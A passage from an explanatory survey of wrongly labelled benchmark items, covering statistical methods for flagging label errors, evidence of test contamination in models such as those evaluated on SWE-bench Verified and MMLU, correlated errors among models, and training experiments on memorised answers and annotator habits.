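This case is weaker evidence about memorisation than the word sense results, because the revision mostly removed badly written problems. DeepSeek-R1 evidently did worse on those than the other models, which may have memorised the expected answers but may also have been better at inferring the intended meaning.

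Rankings changed much less on ImageNet-Hard, where Guo re-scored 103 image classifiers in two ways. Strict scoring, the method described earlier, accepts only the objects that human annotators found in the picture, and it raised the best model's accuracy by one percentage point. Lenient scoring also accepts the original label, even if that label is wrong. It raised the same model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5% on a slightly larger set of pictures.

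Lenient scoring can never lower a score, so it can't show that a model has repeated wrong labels. Most of the eight-point gain disappeared under strict scoring, which removed credit for naming objects that were not there. A researcher who used only lenient scoring would greatly overestimate how much the old labels had lowered the model's score.

The order of the models was nearly the same under both methods. Guo measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It was 0.95 for lenient scoring and 0.93 for strict scoring, so about 3% of model pairs swapped order. Under strict scoring, no top-ten model moved by more than two places. The 103 models range from very old to recent, so many of the gaps between them were probably too large for the corrections to reverse.

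New labels could not remove the disadvantage of CLIP ViT-L/14, the model whose failures had determined which pictures went into ImageNet-Hard. It ranked last of the 103 models on the original labels and rose only to 101st under lenient scoring. Choosing pictures by its failures clearly hurt it, whereas choosing items by one model's disagreements may have helped that model in the word sense benchmark.

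Even when the ranking is stable, corrections can change a conclusion about a whole group of models. Guo compared the ImageNet-Hard scores of 22 models trained on captioned images with the scores predicted from their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. On average, the models scored 3.7 points below the prediction on the original labels and 2.1 points above it on corrected labels for the whole benchmark. However, AI judges supplied many of those corrections, choosing from options that a model of the same type as the 22 had helped to suggest. On the half of the benchmark with human corrections, the models still scored 8.4 points below the prediction, compared with 12.5 points on the original labels.

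## Comparing many models on wrongly labelled items

In the word sense audit, one model's disagreements with the key decided which labels the reviewers saw, which made the results hard to interpret. Comparing many models of different ability provides more information. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones when the label is correct. When it is wrong, they tend to find the true answer and lose the point, while weaker models still sometimes match the key by guessing or making the same mistake.

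Land and Bikel found a clear case of a wrong label in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game and Julie scores 4 fewer, which is 10. In the next game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first, which is 4. Sasha's total is therefore 18, which is among the options, but the answer key lists 14. A model that is better at following the steps is less likely to match the key.

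### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key on an item is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

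Each item has four parameters:

- b is the difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- a is the discrimination, which sets how sharply P changes around that point.
- c is the floor, the match rate of very weak models.
- d is the ceiling, the match rate of an arbitrarily strong model.

This ceiling applies to a single item, whereas the label-error ceiling applies to a whole benchmark. The value of d should be close to 1 for a sound item and close to 0 for an item with a wrong label.

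Estimating d directly was unreliable because the fitting procedure can settle on a poor combination of the four parameters. For one mislabelled item, it gave a ceiling of 0.73, which doesn't look especially suspicious. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, refitting the other three parameters each time. With d = 0, the curve falls from c towards zero as ability rises.

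The table shows both curves for an invented four-option item with a = 1.5, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Model | Ability θ | Chance of matching the key if d = 1 | Chance of matching the key if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −2 | 29% | 24% |
| Average | 0 | 63% | 13% |
| Strong | 2 | 96% | 1% |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two don't. The probability of that pattern is about 0.004 if the ceiling is 1 and about 0.21 if it is 0, so the pattern is more than 50 times as likely under the second curve. Land and Bikel take the logarithm of each model's probability, average over the models and subtract the result for d = 1 from the result for d = 0. If the difference is positive, they flag the item as likely to be wrongly labelled.

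The method needs a measure of ability that wrong labels haven't distorted. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the results broadly agreed with the models' overall ranking. They then held those abilities fixed while fitting each item separately, including the ones they had left out.

### How reliable the flags are

Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. Three benchmarks have factual multiple-choice questions. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request. The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding those with no clearly better answer, 95% had wrong labels.

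GPT-5.4 judged whether each label was right after reading the item and other models' arguments for and against the label, so the 95% measures how often the statistical method agrees with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but Land and Bikel got almost the same ranking of items when they repeated the analysis without it. Its own answers therefore had little effect on the ranking, though it may still share mistakes with the other 113 models. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves, except those from one expert-level science benchmark, and confirmed many of the errors.

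Much of the information comes from strong models disagreeing with the answer key. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models did not give the key's answer gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The full method does better but needs a fairly large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

The method can flag correct labels, and may have done so on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark. Its wrong options are designed to tempt non-experts, and each question was included only after two independent experts had answered it correctly. The method flagged six of its 165 questions. Land and Bikel think weak models guessed at random on these while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option, so the match rate fell as ability rose even though the label was right. They assumed the GPQA labels were right without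 checking them, so some of the six may be real errors. The models' answers alone can't settle this, because a wrong label would also make the match rate fall as ability rises.

Like one-sided review, the method can't find a wrong label that every model repeats. Items where every model matches the label give no information about ability, so Land and Bikel removed them before fitting. They also removed 27 items that every general-purpose model had missed, but examined these by hand. They judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste.

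### Looking for items that don't fit the rest

The method of Truong and colleagues, which found the faulty GSM8K problems mentioned earlier, rests on a simpler assumption. If a model's average score is an adequate summary of its ability, then each item needs only one parameter, its difficulty z:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

This is the four-parameter formula with a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1. Under this formula, a model that answers one item correctly is more likely to answer any other item correctly, so results on any two items should be positively correlated. Truong and colleagues look for items whose average correlation with the rest of the benchmark is unusually low or negative.

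Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious items. This figure isn't comparable with Land and Bikel's 95%, because an AI model judged the items in their study and the benchmarks were mostly different. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues' approach led an expert to 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

The correlations pick up many faults besides wrong labels. In one GSM8K problem, the total cost is $7, but the grader rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault, and about 28 of those had a grading fault. One safety benchmark item used slang to request a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored higher than models that understood the slang. To find out whether a model repeats wrong labels, an evaluator therefore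 has to review the flagged items and keep only those whose labels are wrong.

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In their tests, precision improved as they added more models and more organisations, since models with similar training add little new information.

### A reward model that matched 78% of the flagged labels

Once researchers have a list of probable wrong labels, they can look for models that match unusually many of them. Land and Bikel found Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, the reward model mentioned earlier, this way. It matched the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, while its peers matched 38%. Most of these items offer only two responses, so guessing would match the key nearly half the time. The other reward models matched it less often than guessing would, as one would expect if they usually recognise the better response.

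The anomaly is specific to one reward model and one kind of benchmark. The other five reward models in the comparison behaved much like ordinary language models, so reward models in general don't seem to favour wrong labels. No reward model stood out on the factual questions.

Land and Bikel suggested two causes, contamination and tuning. Contamination is plausible because Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million preference pairs from public data sets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources. Tuning could have happened if the developers generated training data that resembled the benchmarks or kept whichever version scored best.

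The answers don't distinguish the two because both lead the model to choose what the key lists. Telling them apart would require searching the training data for benchmark items and finding out how the developers chose the final version. Skywork released training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for this one.

Choosing the best of several similar versions of a model probably can't explain a figure like 78%. Suppose a benchmark has 950 sound items and 50 wrong labels, and a developer trains 20 versions of a model. On average they match 90% of the sound labels and 40% of the wrong ones, with independent random variation on each item. The best version will match about 18 more labels than the average, but only about two of those will be wrong labels, raising its match rate on them to about 45%. A much larger increase would require versions that differ in some systematic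 preference, or training data modelled on the benchmark.

A model that has learned to prefer short responses could match many wrong labels without having seen them. In the hardest chat questions of RM-Bench, one of the preference benchmarks, the response labelled as better is always the concise one, and the other is long and detailed. The designers wanted to test whether models prefer style to substance, but some of the concise responses are useless. One should have been a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, but is only a sentence restating the task. The method flagged 32% of the items it analysed in this group. Land and Bikel accept that a model can share a benchmark's labelling rule for reasons other than contamination, and treat a high match rate as a reason to investigate the model's training.

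### MMLU's law and logic questions

The evidence for memorisation in MMLU is weaker. Gema and colleagues found high scores on flawed items in professional law and formal logic, but most of those items have several correct options rather than wrong labels.

We can use the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of MMLU's ceiling to roughly estimate how often a well-informed model with no knowledge of the answer key should match the key on wrongly labelled items.

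| | Professional law | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Several correct options | 11 | 9 |
| Unclear question or options | 5 | 1 |
| No correct option | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong label | 2 | 1 |
| All flawed items | 18 | 13 |
| Expected match rate | 38–58% | 40–46% |

These rates are well above zero, but in law they are below the 61–77% that ten leading models scored on the sound questions. Choosing at random between two correct options therefore doesn't fully explain the results. However, law exams often ask for the best answer, so a model that can tell which of two defensible options an examiner would prefer will match the key more than half the time. The samples are also small. With 18 items, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points, so a match rate of 70% could easily come from a model whose true rate is 50%.

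Virology is a better test because 33 of its 100 questions have wrong labels. The same ten models scored 55–60% on all the virology questions and 86–93% on the sound ones. A model that had memorised the answer key would have scored about the same on both, so the results count against wholesale memorisation.

Some of the underlying scores also contain mistakes. For human sexuality, Gema and colleagues list GPT-4 at 91% on all questions and 43% on the sound ones. But 83 of the 100 sampled questions are sound, so a model that got only 43% of those right could score at most 53% overall. This doesn't directly affect the law and logic results, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences in the same comparison.

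### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

Coding provides much stronger evidence of contamination, because a correct answer is a piece of software, which is hard to match by luck. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from the public history of Python projects. In each task, the model must fix a problem in a project's code.

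OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail missing from the description. For example, one task is to show type hints in diagrams, but its tests fail unless the solution includes a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Such a test is much like a wrong label, because a program can do everything in the description and still fail. Passing it is also stronger evidence of memorisation than matching a wrong label on a multiple-choice question, because a model is much less likely to guess an arbitrary name than one of four letters.

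GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, so it had evidently learned about the change from public material. If it solved all 31 tasks only because of such knowledge, that knowledge added 6.2 points to its score, and knowledge of other tasks could have added more.

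OpenAI then tested for memorisation directly. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original human-written fix, and up to 15 turns to draw this information out of three other models. A separate check confirmed that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three models produced details that ability alone couldn't have produced. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original fixes from a fragment of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recalled the exact text pattern introduced in the fix.

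This shows that all three models had met some of the tasks or their solutions in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, or that they had seen the benchmark itself, since they could have learned the solutions from the projects' code and release notes, which are public and widely copied. A human programmer who knows Django well might also remember `edit_only`. But knowing the solution, whatever the source, spoils a test of whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

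The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix there. Memorisation of whole solutions is therefore less likely to explain the high scores on that benchmark's broken tasks, although models could still have memorised small details such as a function's name.

### Errors that models share

Both statistical methods treat each model's answers as fairly independent evidence about the label, but models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 71, on the MMLU questions that both had missed. The average pair chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if both had picked at random among the three options not marked correct. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions with up to ten options, pairs agreed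 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

More accurate models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to MMLU results and estimated that two average models agree on about 60% of the questions both miss, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only about two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, using a measure that accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

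As in the MMStar audit, some of these shared errors are really correct answers to wrongly labelled questions. This matters more for strong models because they have fewer real errors. But it can't explain the whole effect. Suppose two models both miss 1,000 MMLU questions and choose the same answer on 700 of them. MMLU has about 200 wrong labels and about 216 questions with several correct options. Even if all 416 were among the 700, the models would still agree on 284 of the other 584 questions, or 49%, well above a third.

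Shared errors also affect AI systems that judge other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the key and found that this judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. An AI auditor that checks an answer key could make both kinds of error.

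### Why consensus among models is weak proof

When models' errors are independent, agreement among many models is very strong evidence, because nine models would almost never choose the same wrong option by accident. Correlated errors make this much more likely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

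Errors that models share can make an audit much less reliable. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 20 of them wrongly labelled, and nine models all give the true answer on 14 of those 20. If the models' errors are independent, the models will almost never all give the same wrong answer to one of the 980 correctly labelled items, so a label that all nine disagree with is almost certainly wrong. But if all nine give the same wrong answer on 2% of the correctly labelled items, there will be about 20 more unanimous disagreements. Only 14 of the roughly 34 disputed labels, or about 41%, will then be wrong. Adding more models that make the same errors won't raise this percentage.

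A model can also repeat an answer very consistently for reasons unrelated to the truth. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Yet when nearly all models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the question is often flawed. In results from 37 models on MMLU-Pro, Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same answer and the key listed another. Six of the seven had a wrong label or several correct options. Seven questions are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that such agreement is a good reason to review a label. Weaker agreement is much less informative. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, but they usually didn't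 come close to agreeing on one alternative, and Bradley thinks most of the questions that models miss are labelled correctly.

Researchers also lose information if they record only whether each answer matched the key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* presents the MMLU results this way. On one question, about a law on political candidates, none of the 71 models matched the key. They may have agreed on a better answer or split among the other three options, but results in this form don't show which.

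Consensus is hardest to interpret when there is no calculation or source to check, as with human preferences between chatbot replies. After auditing HH-RLHF, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* compared the human choices with the preferences of three models that had not served as arbitrators (reviewers) in the audit. These models disagreed with the human choice on about 37% of all pairs, but on 73–83% of the pairs where an arbitrator had judged it wrong. When all three arbitrators had judged it wrong, the figure rose to 87–95%.

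These percentages show that AI models agree about which human choices are mistaken. The models may be right, and some of the choices do look like errors, such as preferring harmful instructions to a safe refusal. But the paper acknowledges that the models and arbitrators may share preferences, and no new human annotators checked the verdicts. The selection of pairs also favours disagreement with the human labels, because the researchers identified suspicious pairs using the probabilities that one Qwen model gave to the human choices, and two of the three models they later compared were Qwen models. The arbitrators gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs.

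A reason that people can check is much better evidence than a count of votes. One MMLU-Pro question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path before it hits the ground. Land and Bikel found the question in a later benchmark built from MMLU-Pro. The answer key says 198.7 metres, but the original calculus problem gives 209.1 metres. Anyone can confirm the second figure by calculating the curve's length, so the label would be wrong even if every model had matched it.

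## Training experiments on memorised answers and labelling habits

When a trained model matches a wrong label, its answer doesn't usually show whether it remembered the item or learned the annotators' habits. Training experiments can distinguish these explanations because researchers control what each model sees and can compare models trained on different data.

### Planting test items in the training data

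Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran an early experiment of this kind with BERT, a small language model by today's standards. They randomly split a test set in half and mixed labelled copies of one half into the Wikipedia text they trained the model on. They then trained it further on the task and compared its scores on the two halves. Because the split was random, only exposure or chance could explain a higher score on the seen half.

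They measured separately whether the model had stored a label and whether it used that label. To test storage, they hid the label at the end of each test item and had the model fill it in before any training on the task. They measured memorisation as the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen items. They then trained the model on the task and measured the gap in task scores between seen and unseen items, which they called exploitation.

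The two measures could differ greatly. On a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, 200 copies of the data produced a memorisation gap of 60 points and an exploitation gap of almost 40. With 100 copies and far more Wikipedia text, the memorisation gap was 15 points but the exploitation gap was under one. Test items raised the task score by up to 17 points when they appeared in the first third of training. They did not raise it when they appeared in the last third, although the model could still fill in many of the labels.

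A model can be trained on a test item, and even be able to reproduce its label, without scoring any higher. Magar and Schwartz caution that their results may not hold for larger models.

### What stored answers should do to wrong labels

A model that uses stored answers should gain much more on wrong labels than on sound ones, because it has more to gain there. Suppose that without any memory of the test, a model matches the key on a share a of the sound items and a share m₀ of the wrong labels. If it then uses a stored answer on a share s of all items, regardless of whether the label is right, its match rates rise by

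gain on sound items = s(1 − a)

gain on wrong labels = s(1 − m₀)

Without stored answers, a model might match the label on 90% of sound items (a) and 10% of wrongly labelled items (m₀). Using stored answers on 30% of the items would raise these rates to 93% and 37%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the total score would rise only from 86.0% to 90.2%.

In a split-half experiment, the match rate on wrong labels would be 37% in the seen half and 10% in the unseen half. A labelling habit would raise the rate equally in both halves. Magar and Schwartz did not make this comparison.

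### Correcting inflated scores with planted items

Developers can also plant test items in training data to find out how much contamination has raised a score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, using Hubble, a family of paired language models. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus items from five benchmarks, including MMLU. Each item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The ordinary model's score shows what the other model would have scored without the exposure.

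Wei and colleagues' best general method makes two predictions for each test item. The first is the probability p that the model has memorised the item, which they estimate from how readily the model predicts the item's least likely words. The planted items show how to convert this measure into a probability. The second is the probability q that the model would have matched the key without exposure, which they estimate from another model's confidence in the key's answer. If y is 1 when the model matched the key and 0 when it didn't, the corrected result for the item is

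corrected result = pq + (1 − p)y

A match on an item that the model has probably memorised therefore counts for little more than q.

The table shows the typical error of the MMLU score, in percentage points, when 30% of the test items are contaminated. "Dropping" means giving less weight to items that the model has probably memorised, without predicting what it would otherwise have answered.

| Contaminated items | No correction | Dropping | Both predictions |
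|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

A single copy makes little difference to the score and is hard to detect. With many copies, the correction removes most of the error if the contaminated items are a random selection, but it makes the score worse if they are all easy.

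The result for hard items is the most informative about wrong labels. Only 30% of the items were contaminated, so exposure could raise the score by at most 30 points, and the actual gain was about 29. The exposed model must have matched the key on nearly all of the contaminated items, while the unexposed model matched almost none. Unexposed models also rarely match wrong labels, so a model trained on a wrong label 64 times or more would probably repeat it. However, Hubble's models are fairly weak, and they missed most of the hard items because they lacked the knowledge to answer them. A stronger model that would otherwise answer correctly might not adopt a wrong label so easily.

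Wei and colleagues did not examine wrong labels separately, but their models could provide a direct test. Some of MMLU's 107 questions with known wrong labels may be in the planted data. Comparing the twin models on those questions would show how many copies of a question a model must be trained on before it chooses the key's wrong answer over the correct one.

The correction removes the effect of exposure but leaves the errors in the answer key. Even a perfectly corrected score is what an unexposed model would get when graded against the same wrong labels.

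### Rewriting the questions

Researchers can look for memorised answers in a finished model by rewriting the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers mixed copies of the MATH test set, a collection of competition problems, into training data. They then tested the models on modified versions, including one with new numbers and therefore new answers, and concluded that the gains in score came from memorisation rather than better mathematics. Changing the numbers has much the same effect as a wrong label, because the stored answer no longer fits the question. The researchers also found that a given number of copies had a weaker effect when they added fresh text to the training data.

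Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, had GPT-4o reword each question in MMLU and in a new set they had collected from more than a thousand websites. They then shuffled the options. The table gives the scores of three models before and after these two steps.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, reworded and shuffled | 85.0 | 67.3 | 65.2 |
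| New questions, original | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| New questions, reworded and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |

Rewriting the questions lowered the models' scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points on MMLU and by 1.9 to 2.5 points on the new questions. Some of the drop is probably unrelated to memory, since rewording can make a question less clear. The difference between the two drops, 0.9 to 1.6 points, is a better estimate of how much the models relied on MMLU's exact form. This estimate could be too low, because the new questions also came from public websites and the models may have seen some of them.

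This is much smaller than the overall gap between the two benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the finished version of MMLU-CF, but more than half of that gap existed before any rewriting. Zhao and colleagues had deliberately selected fairly difficult questions, and they then made many of them harder by replacing one option with "None of the other choices".

They also gave 40 models the questions without the answer options and checked whether the models could produce the options word for word. About a tenth of the models did so for 1–5% of a sample of MMLU questions, and the rest for less than 1%. No model reached 0.2% on the new questions. Some models had evidently memorised parts of MMLU, but such exact recall was rare.

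Rewriting the questions should reduce a memorising model's match rate most on the wrong labels. Once the model no longer recognises a question, it has to work out the answer, which will usually match a correct label but usually not a wrong one. GPT-4o's extra loss of 1.1 points would imply that it relied on memorised wording for roughly 7% of MMLU. Its match rate on wrong labels should then also fall by about seven points, or around seven of the 107 known cases. That is too few for a clear result, and Zhao and colleagues report only total scores for the rewritten tests.

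### Planting wrong answers

*Reason to Rote* (2025) comes closer to a direct test, although it used arithmetic instead of a benchmark. The researchers trained language models on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true sum is 5485). At first the models learned addition from the correct examples and applied it to the mislabelled ones. By step 4,000 of training, one model gave the true answer to almost all the mislabelled sums, though it had never seen those true answers. The model memorised the wrong answers only later in training.

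If the same is true of language models and benchmark questions, a low match rate on wrong labels doesn't prove that the key was absent from a model's training data. The wrong labels may have appeared too few times to override what the model had learned elsewhere. This is another reason to be cautious about the word sense results, where leading models repeated few of the old key's errors. But addition follows a rule that a model can apply to any sum, and no such rule answers a factual question about viruses. A model may learn a wrong label more readily if nothing else it has learned contradicts it.

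The obvious next experiment is to add a benchmark with known wrong labels to a model's training data, vary the number of copies, and measure how often the model's answers match those labels. Nobody seems to have published such a result.

### Why models learn some errors and ignore others

Labelling habits, unlike stored answers, can raise a model's match rate on wrong labels only if the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern.

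Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong in both the training and test data of a benchmark. Within any group of similar items, about 90% of the labels are still right, so a model that learns the most common label for each kind of item learns the right one. On the test it gives the true answer every time and scores 90%, the label-error ceiling.

Now suppose that the errors all fall on one recognisable kind of item, which makes up 10% of the data and always gets the same wrong label. The model learns that label and scores 100% on the test without having seen any test items. Its score is ten points above the ceiling, although its true accuracy is only 90%.

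This can happen even if the annotators are not completely consistent. If they mislabel that kind of item 60% of the time, the wrong label is still the most common one, so the model gives it every time. Only 6% of all labels are now wrong, so the ceiling is 94%. The model matches those wrong labels but misses the items of that kind that the annotators labelled correctly, which are 4% of the benchmark, so it scores 96%. It is less accurate than the annotators because it always makes a mistake that they make 60% of the time, but it still scores above the ceiling. If they made the mistake only 40% of the time, the model would learn the right label instead.

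A large model can memorise random errors in its training data as well, but that doesn't help it predict random errors in new items.

### A document collection with consistent errors

RVL-CDIP, a standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, shows what consistent errors do in practice. It has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, including a test set of 40,000. The pages come from records that lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an audit in which seven undergraduates spent about two years checking every page.

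The audit found that 10.5% of the pages were flawed. About 5.2% fitted none of the categories, 1.5% fitted more than one, and 3.8% had a wrong label. The labels began as tags that non-specialists had added to the documents for use in the lawsuits. The benchmark's makers never published definitions of the categories, so the auditors had to write their own.

The labelling errors follow consistent patterns. Memos made up 84% of the pages that the auditors moved out of the letter category, and budgets made up 87% of those they moved out of the invoice category. One placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" belongs in no category, but most copies are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 copies in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with a different label.

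### Scores above the label-error ceiling

The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, from a model called LayoutLLM. This is far above the 89% of test pages that have no flaws but, as with MMLU, only the wrong labels set a firm limit.

LayoutLLM exceeds that limit too. The auditors found wrong labels on 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages, so a model that never matched a wrong label could score at most 97.1%. LayoutLLM missed only 480 pages. Even if all of those misses were on wrongly labelled pages, it must have matched the other 686 wrong labels, or 59% of them. Two other published scores, 97.7% and 97.17%, are also above the limit and imply match rates of at least 21% and 3% respectively.

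This conclusion depends on the auditors' definitions, and Larson and Leach acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Across the whole collection, about a fifth of the corrected labels were changed from letter to memo. If the test set has the same proportion and all of those corrections are mistaken, LayoutLLM must still have matched nearly half of the remaining wrong labels.

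LayoutLLM's developers have not released the trained classifier, but Larson and Leach trained other models on the original labels and compared them with models that had no training on RVL-CDIP. The table shows two models from each group. Several figures are approximate because they were calculated from the published accuracies with and without the flawed pages.

| Model | Trained on RVL-CDIP | Matches key on sound pages | Gives corrected label where key was wrong | Matches key on flawed or unsettled pages |
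|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | Yes | 97% | 16% | 77% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Yes | 93% | 35% | 58% |
| Jev 1.13 | No | 79% | 63% | 21% |
| SigLIP | No | 61% | 58% | 17% |

LayoutLMv3, which reads both the text and the page image, is much better than the untrained models on correctly labelled pages. On wrongly labelled pages, it gives the corrected label far less often than they do, and it gives the original wrong label 76% of the time. SigLIP, a general model that matches images with descriptions, classifies these documents poorly but is about as accurate on the wrongly labelled pages as on the correctly labelled ones. This is what one would expect if it had not learned the annotators' habits.

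### Separating habits from duplicates

LayoutLMv3 could have memorised some of the wrong labels, because about 35% of all test pages and 48% of the wrongly labelled ones have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. A model can classify such a page by recalling the copy's label.

Larson and Leach also give results for the test pages without a detected duplicate. LayoutLMv3's published accuracies imply that it gave the corrected label on between 19% and 27% of the 602 wrongly labelled pages in that group, compared with about 8% of those with a duplicate. Duplicates therefore made the copying worse, but the model still did not give the corrected label on about three-quarters of the pages without a known duplicate. Most of those answers were probably the old label, which makes a labelling habit a better explanation for them than memorisation. Some of these pages may still have had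 duplicates, because the search misses about one in six.

Part of the habit depends on lawyers' identification codes rather than the documents' content. These codes appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier that uses only the codes is right 69% of the time. The codes show where a page sat in the archive, which often predicts the label. Trained image models used them mostly to guess labels that the pages' content could not justify. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the models lost 12 to 18 points on pages that had no single correct category or whose status the auditors could not settle, but only two to four points on the others.

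Learning these habits made the models worse at classifying documents from elsewhere. On 1,002 new pages from other sources, LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% after training on the original labels and 97.2% after training on the corrected ones. Almost all of the improvement was on handwritten pages. The auditors who corrected the labels also collected the new pages and wrote the category definitions, so this test may favour models trained on their corrections. However, SigLIP 2, a later version of SigLIP that was not trained on the corrections, scored 93% on the new pages and only 54% on the original test.

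Consistent errors are also hard to find automatically. A popular method trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability. On RVL-CDIP, it found only 11% to 23% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the errors and assigned them a high probability.

### Learning individual annotators

Some habits are specific to individual annotators. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language data sets in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. Models scored higher when the input identified the worker who wrote each example, and they could recognise the most productive workers from the examples alone. They often scored lower on examples by workers who were not represented in the training data.

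Geva and colleagues recommended using different annotators for the training and test sets. The usual random split of one dataset puts the same annotators' habits in both sets, so a model gets credit for learning them. Using separate annotators would also help explain a high match rate on wrong labels. If the rate fell sharply with new annotators, the model had probably learned the original annotators' habits. If it stayed high, both groups might make the same mistakes, or the model might have learned them elsewhere.

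### Retraining older systems on new labels

If a model learns its annotators' errors, better training labels should improve it even when nothing else changes. Philippov and colleagues tested this on SemCor, a collection of 226,036 words in context that human annotators labelled with WordNet senses. Developers have long used it to train word sense systems. GPT-5.5 relabelled the whole collection, and its labels differed from the originals on 21.3% of the words. The researchers then retrained three older systems on the new labels, keeping their design and training settings the same.

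The table shows their accuracy on the 2017 and 2022 test keys, which human annotators made without GPT-5.5.

| System | 2017 key, old training labels | 2017 key, new training labels | Gain on 2017 key | Gain on 2022 key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | +3.4 | +6.2 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | +2.8 | +5.5 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | +2.4 | +5.3 |

These gains are evidence that the systems did not just learn GPT-5.5's arbitrary preferences, because that should have lowered their agreement with human annotators. A second relabelling, by Google's open Gemma 4 31B, produced similar gains.

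The systems learned to imitate GPT-5.5 because it supplied their training labels. This helped because GPT-5.5's labels were, on balance, closer to the human test labels than SemCor's were. The larger gains on the 2022 key suggest that they were closer because they were more accurate. If they had only shared the mistakes in the 2017 key, the gains should have shrunk on the 2022 key, where people had corrected those mistakes.

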